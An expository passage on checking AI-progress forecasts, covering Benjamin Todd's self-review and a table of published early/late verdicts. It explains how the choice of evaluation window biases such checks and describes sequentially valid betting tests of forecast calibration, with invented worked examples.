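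Todd mostly compares central forecasts with the latest figures, without computing percentile ranks or working through a complete list of questions. He does use intervals for his own formal forecasts, which he made after joining LEAP in August 2025. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, both because he expected too little progress. Two of the three inside were not yet final. He thought his forecast of a 6-hour time horizon was on track, but that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies might prove too high. If revenue falls well short, he will also have made a forecast that was too early.

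The starting date affects Todd's verdict. His window starts in April 2025, eighteen months before October 2026 and just after he published an essay on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. He writes that it was then unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, and Todd says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025 and that later ones were more accurate. A window starting in January 2026 would probably make him look less late, though too few of those forecasts have resolved to be sure.

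Starting the evaluation window earlier wouldn't necessarily make forecasters look worse. The AI Digest survey's median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, though o3's reported score had pushed up many of the answers. Todd made his forecast about eight months after that survey, for a date a year later, and still predicted only 32%.

Todd also thinks he misread how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he tended to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%. When a score is low, this error makes a forecast for the next few months only slightly less accurate, but it makes a longer-range forecast much less accurate.

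### The published verdicts by window

This table lists the published checks in order of when the outcomes were assessed. The forecasters and questions differ from row to row, so the table can't show whether forecasting has changed over time.

| Forecasts and checker | Forecasts made | Outcomes read | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions, Dillon | up to 2021 | 2021 | numeric questions evenly split, yes-or-no questions weakly early |
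| Hypermind, Steinhardt | 2021 | June 2022 | late on three of four benchmarks |
| 2016 survey of researchers, Levermore | 2016 | February 2023 | about right in total |
| Metaculus tournament, Prieto | up to 2023 | June 2023 | late on benchmarks, early on computing power and papers |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts | July 2022 | June 2023 | about right |
| 2022 tournament, Forecasting Research Institute | June–October 2022 | mid-2025 | late on four AI questions |
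| AI Digest survey, Epoch AI | November 2024–January 2025 | end of 2025 | close on most benchmarks, late on Cybench and revenue |
| *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo | April 2025 | end of 2025 | early, at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| LEAP on hard coding, Forecasting Research Institute | November–December 2025 | soon after the survey | late |
| Cotra's milestones, Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | August 2026 | somewhat late in her view, about on schedule by count |
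| Several groups, Todd | mostly December 2024–late 2025 | October 2026 | late, except company leaders |
| *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart, Naam | 2025–2026 | June–October 2026 | early on OpenAI's own research tasks |

The window doesn't explain every disagreement. The forecasts in the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* were made within a few months of each other, and both were checked against results from the end of 2025. The survey's forecasts were close or too late, while those in *AI 2027* were too early, because *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than the survey's respondents did. Todd and Naam both used results up to October 2026 but reached opposite verdicts, because Todd looked mainly at benchmarks and revenue, while Naam looked at how long a task AI could handle inside OpenAI.

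### Showing every window

The simplest protection is to fix all three dates before looking at the outcomes. An annual check, for example, could use every forecast that stood on 1 January for a question due on 31 December, with the results read on 31 January to allow for late publication. The rule should also cover panels that answer repeatedly, because if a later round repeats a year-end question, the newer answers can draw on several more months of news. LEAP ran another round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact.

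If the forecasts' outcomes are already known, the checker can publish the verdict for every possible window. In this invented example, a forecaster answers six independent questions each year, and each cell gives the mean rank for one window, from its first year through its last.

| First year | Through 2021 | Through 2022 | Through 2023 | Through 2024 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 61 | 58 | 54 | 58 |
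| 2022 | | 82 | 67 | 59 | 62 |
| 2023 | | | 52 | 47 | 55 |
| 2024 | | | | 42 | 57 |
| 2025 | | | | | 72 |

Someone could make the forecaster look late by reporting only 2022, which has a mean rank of 82 and a p-value of 0.0044, or early by reporting only 2024. All five years together give a mean rank of 58 and a p-value of about 0.15. Even the 2022 result isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 windows, because 15 × 0.0044 is about 0.07.

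Testing more windows makes a false alarm more likely. A checker who runs a test at the 5% significance level after each fifth of a long series, and stops at the first significant result, will reject a calibrated forecaster about 14% of the time. The rate rises to 19% with ten tests and 25% with twenty. Fixing the end date and trying different start dates gives the same rates, because it amounts to reading the series backwards.

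Economists have developed tests that correct for this kind of search. Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue designed tests for when researchers choose how much past data to use in fitting a forecasting model. The tests take the largest or the average result over many window lengths and compare it with a stricter threshold than usual. Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann studied the date that separates the data used to fit a model from the data used to judge it. They found that choosing this date after seeing the results can cause many false rejections, especially when the judging period is short. Both pairs studied comparisons between forecasting models, so their results apply most directly to backtests.

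For percentile ranks, a simulation corrects for picking the most extreme window. The checker replaces every rank with a random number between 0 and 100, searches all the windows for the most extreme result, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated searches whose result is at least as extreme as the real one. If the questions are correlated, the random ranks need the same correlation.

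### A test that allows repeated looks

A checker who follows forecasts as they resolve needs a test that stays valid however often they look. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, build such tests from bets against the forecaster. In a simple version, the checker starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each question by

1 + λ(2u − 1),

where u is the rank on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the checker fixes beforehand. A rank above 0.5 increases the stake and one below 0.5 reduces it. If the forecasts are calibrated, u averages 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The checker can look after every question and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the stake passes 20.

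Here are the ten ranks of the invented late forecaster from the first section, now in the order in which the questions resolved.

| Rank | 63 | 88 | 30 | 95 | 76 | 98 | 48 | 91 | 82 | 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake with λ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Stake with λ = 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 23.3 |

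With λ = 0.9, the test rejects calibration after the tenth question. With λ = 0.5 it doesn't, although the ordinary mean-rank test gave these ranks a p-value of 0.01. The test loses this power because it allows the results to be checked at any time. A larger λ detects a strong lean sooner but loses more of the stake on a contrary result. A single rank of 2 would cut the stake to 14% of its value with λ = 0.9 and to 52% with λ = 0.5. Arnold and colleagues adjust each bet using only the earlier ranks. Their implementation waits for ten ranks before it starts betting, which would use up most AI samples.

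To test for early forecasts, the checker uses a negative λ. To test in both directions, they run one stake for each direction and reject when the average of the two passes 20. To test for overconfidence, they use a different multiplier, 1 + λ(3(2u − 1)² − 1), which is large when u is near 0 or 1 and still averages 1 for a calibrated forecaster. With λ = 0.5, the ten ranks of the overconfident forecaster from the first section raise the stake to 39.

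The test for late forecasts also works with incomplete ranks. Its multiplier rises with u, so using a rank's lowest possible value can't overstate the evidence that forecasts were too late. An outcome above LEAP's upper quartile can count as 75, and an open question about a record score can count at today's rank. The checker has to include all the open questions, because leaving out those that currently rank low would bring back the bias of interim judging.

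Multiplying the results is valid only if the forecaster knew each outcome before making the next forecast. Overlapping forecasts, such as one-year forecasts made every quarter, break this condition, so one surprise could multiply the stake four times. The checker should keep four separate stakes, one for the forecasts made in each quarter of the year, and average them. If the end date is fixed, the threshold for the average is still 20. To be able to stop at any time, the checker can average the highest value each stake has reached, but the threshold then rises to 20 × e × ln 4, or about 75.

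Forecasts made on the same day for the same deadline also don't meet the condition. For these, the checker averages the multipliers, which is valid no matter how correlated the questions are. The average has the same form as before, with the year's mean rank in place of u, so each year contributes one multiplier of at most 2. Even if every outcome landed at the top of its forecast, the stake would take five years to pass 20. With a mean rank of 78 every year and λ = 1, it would take seven.
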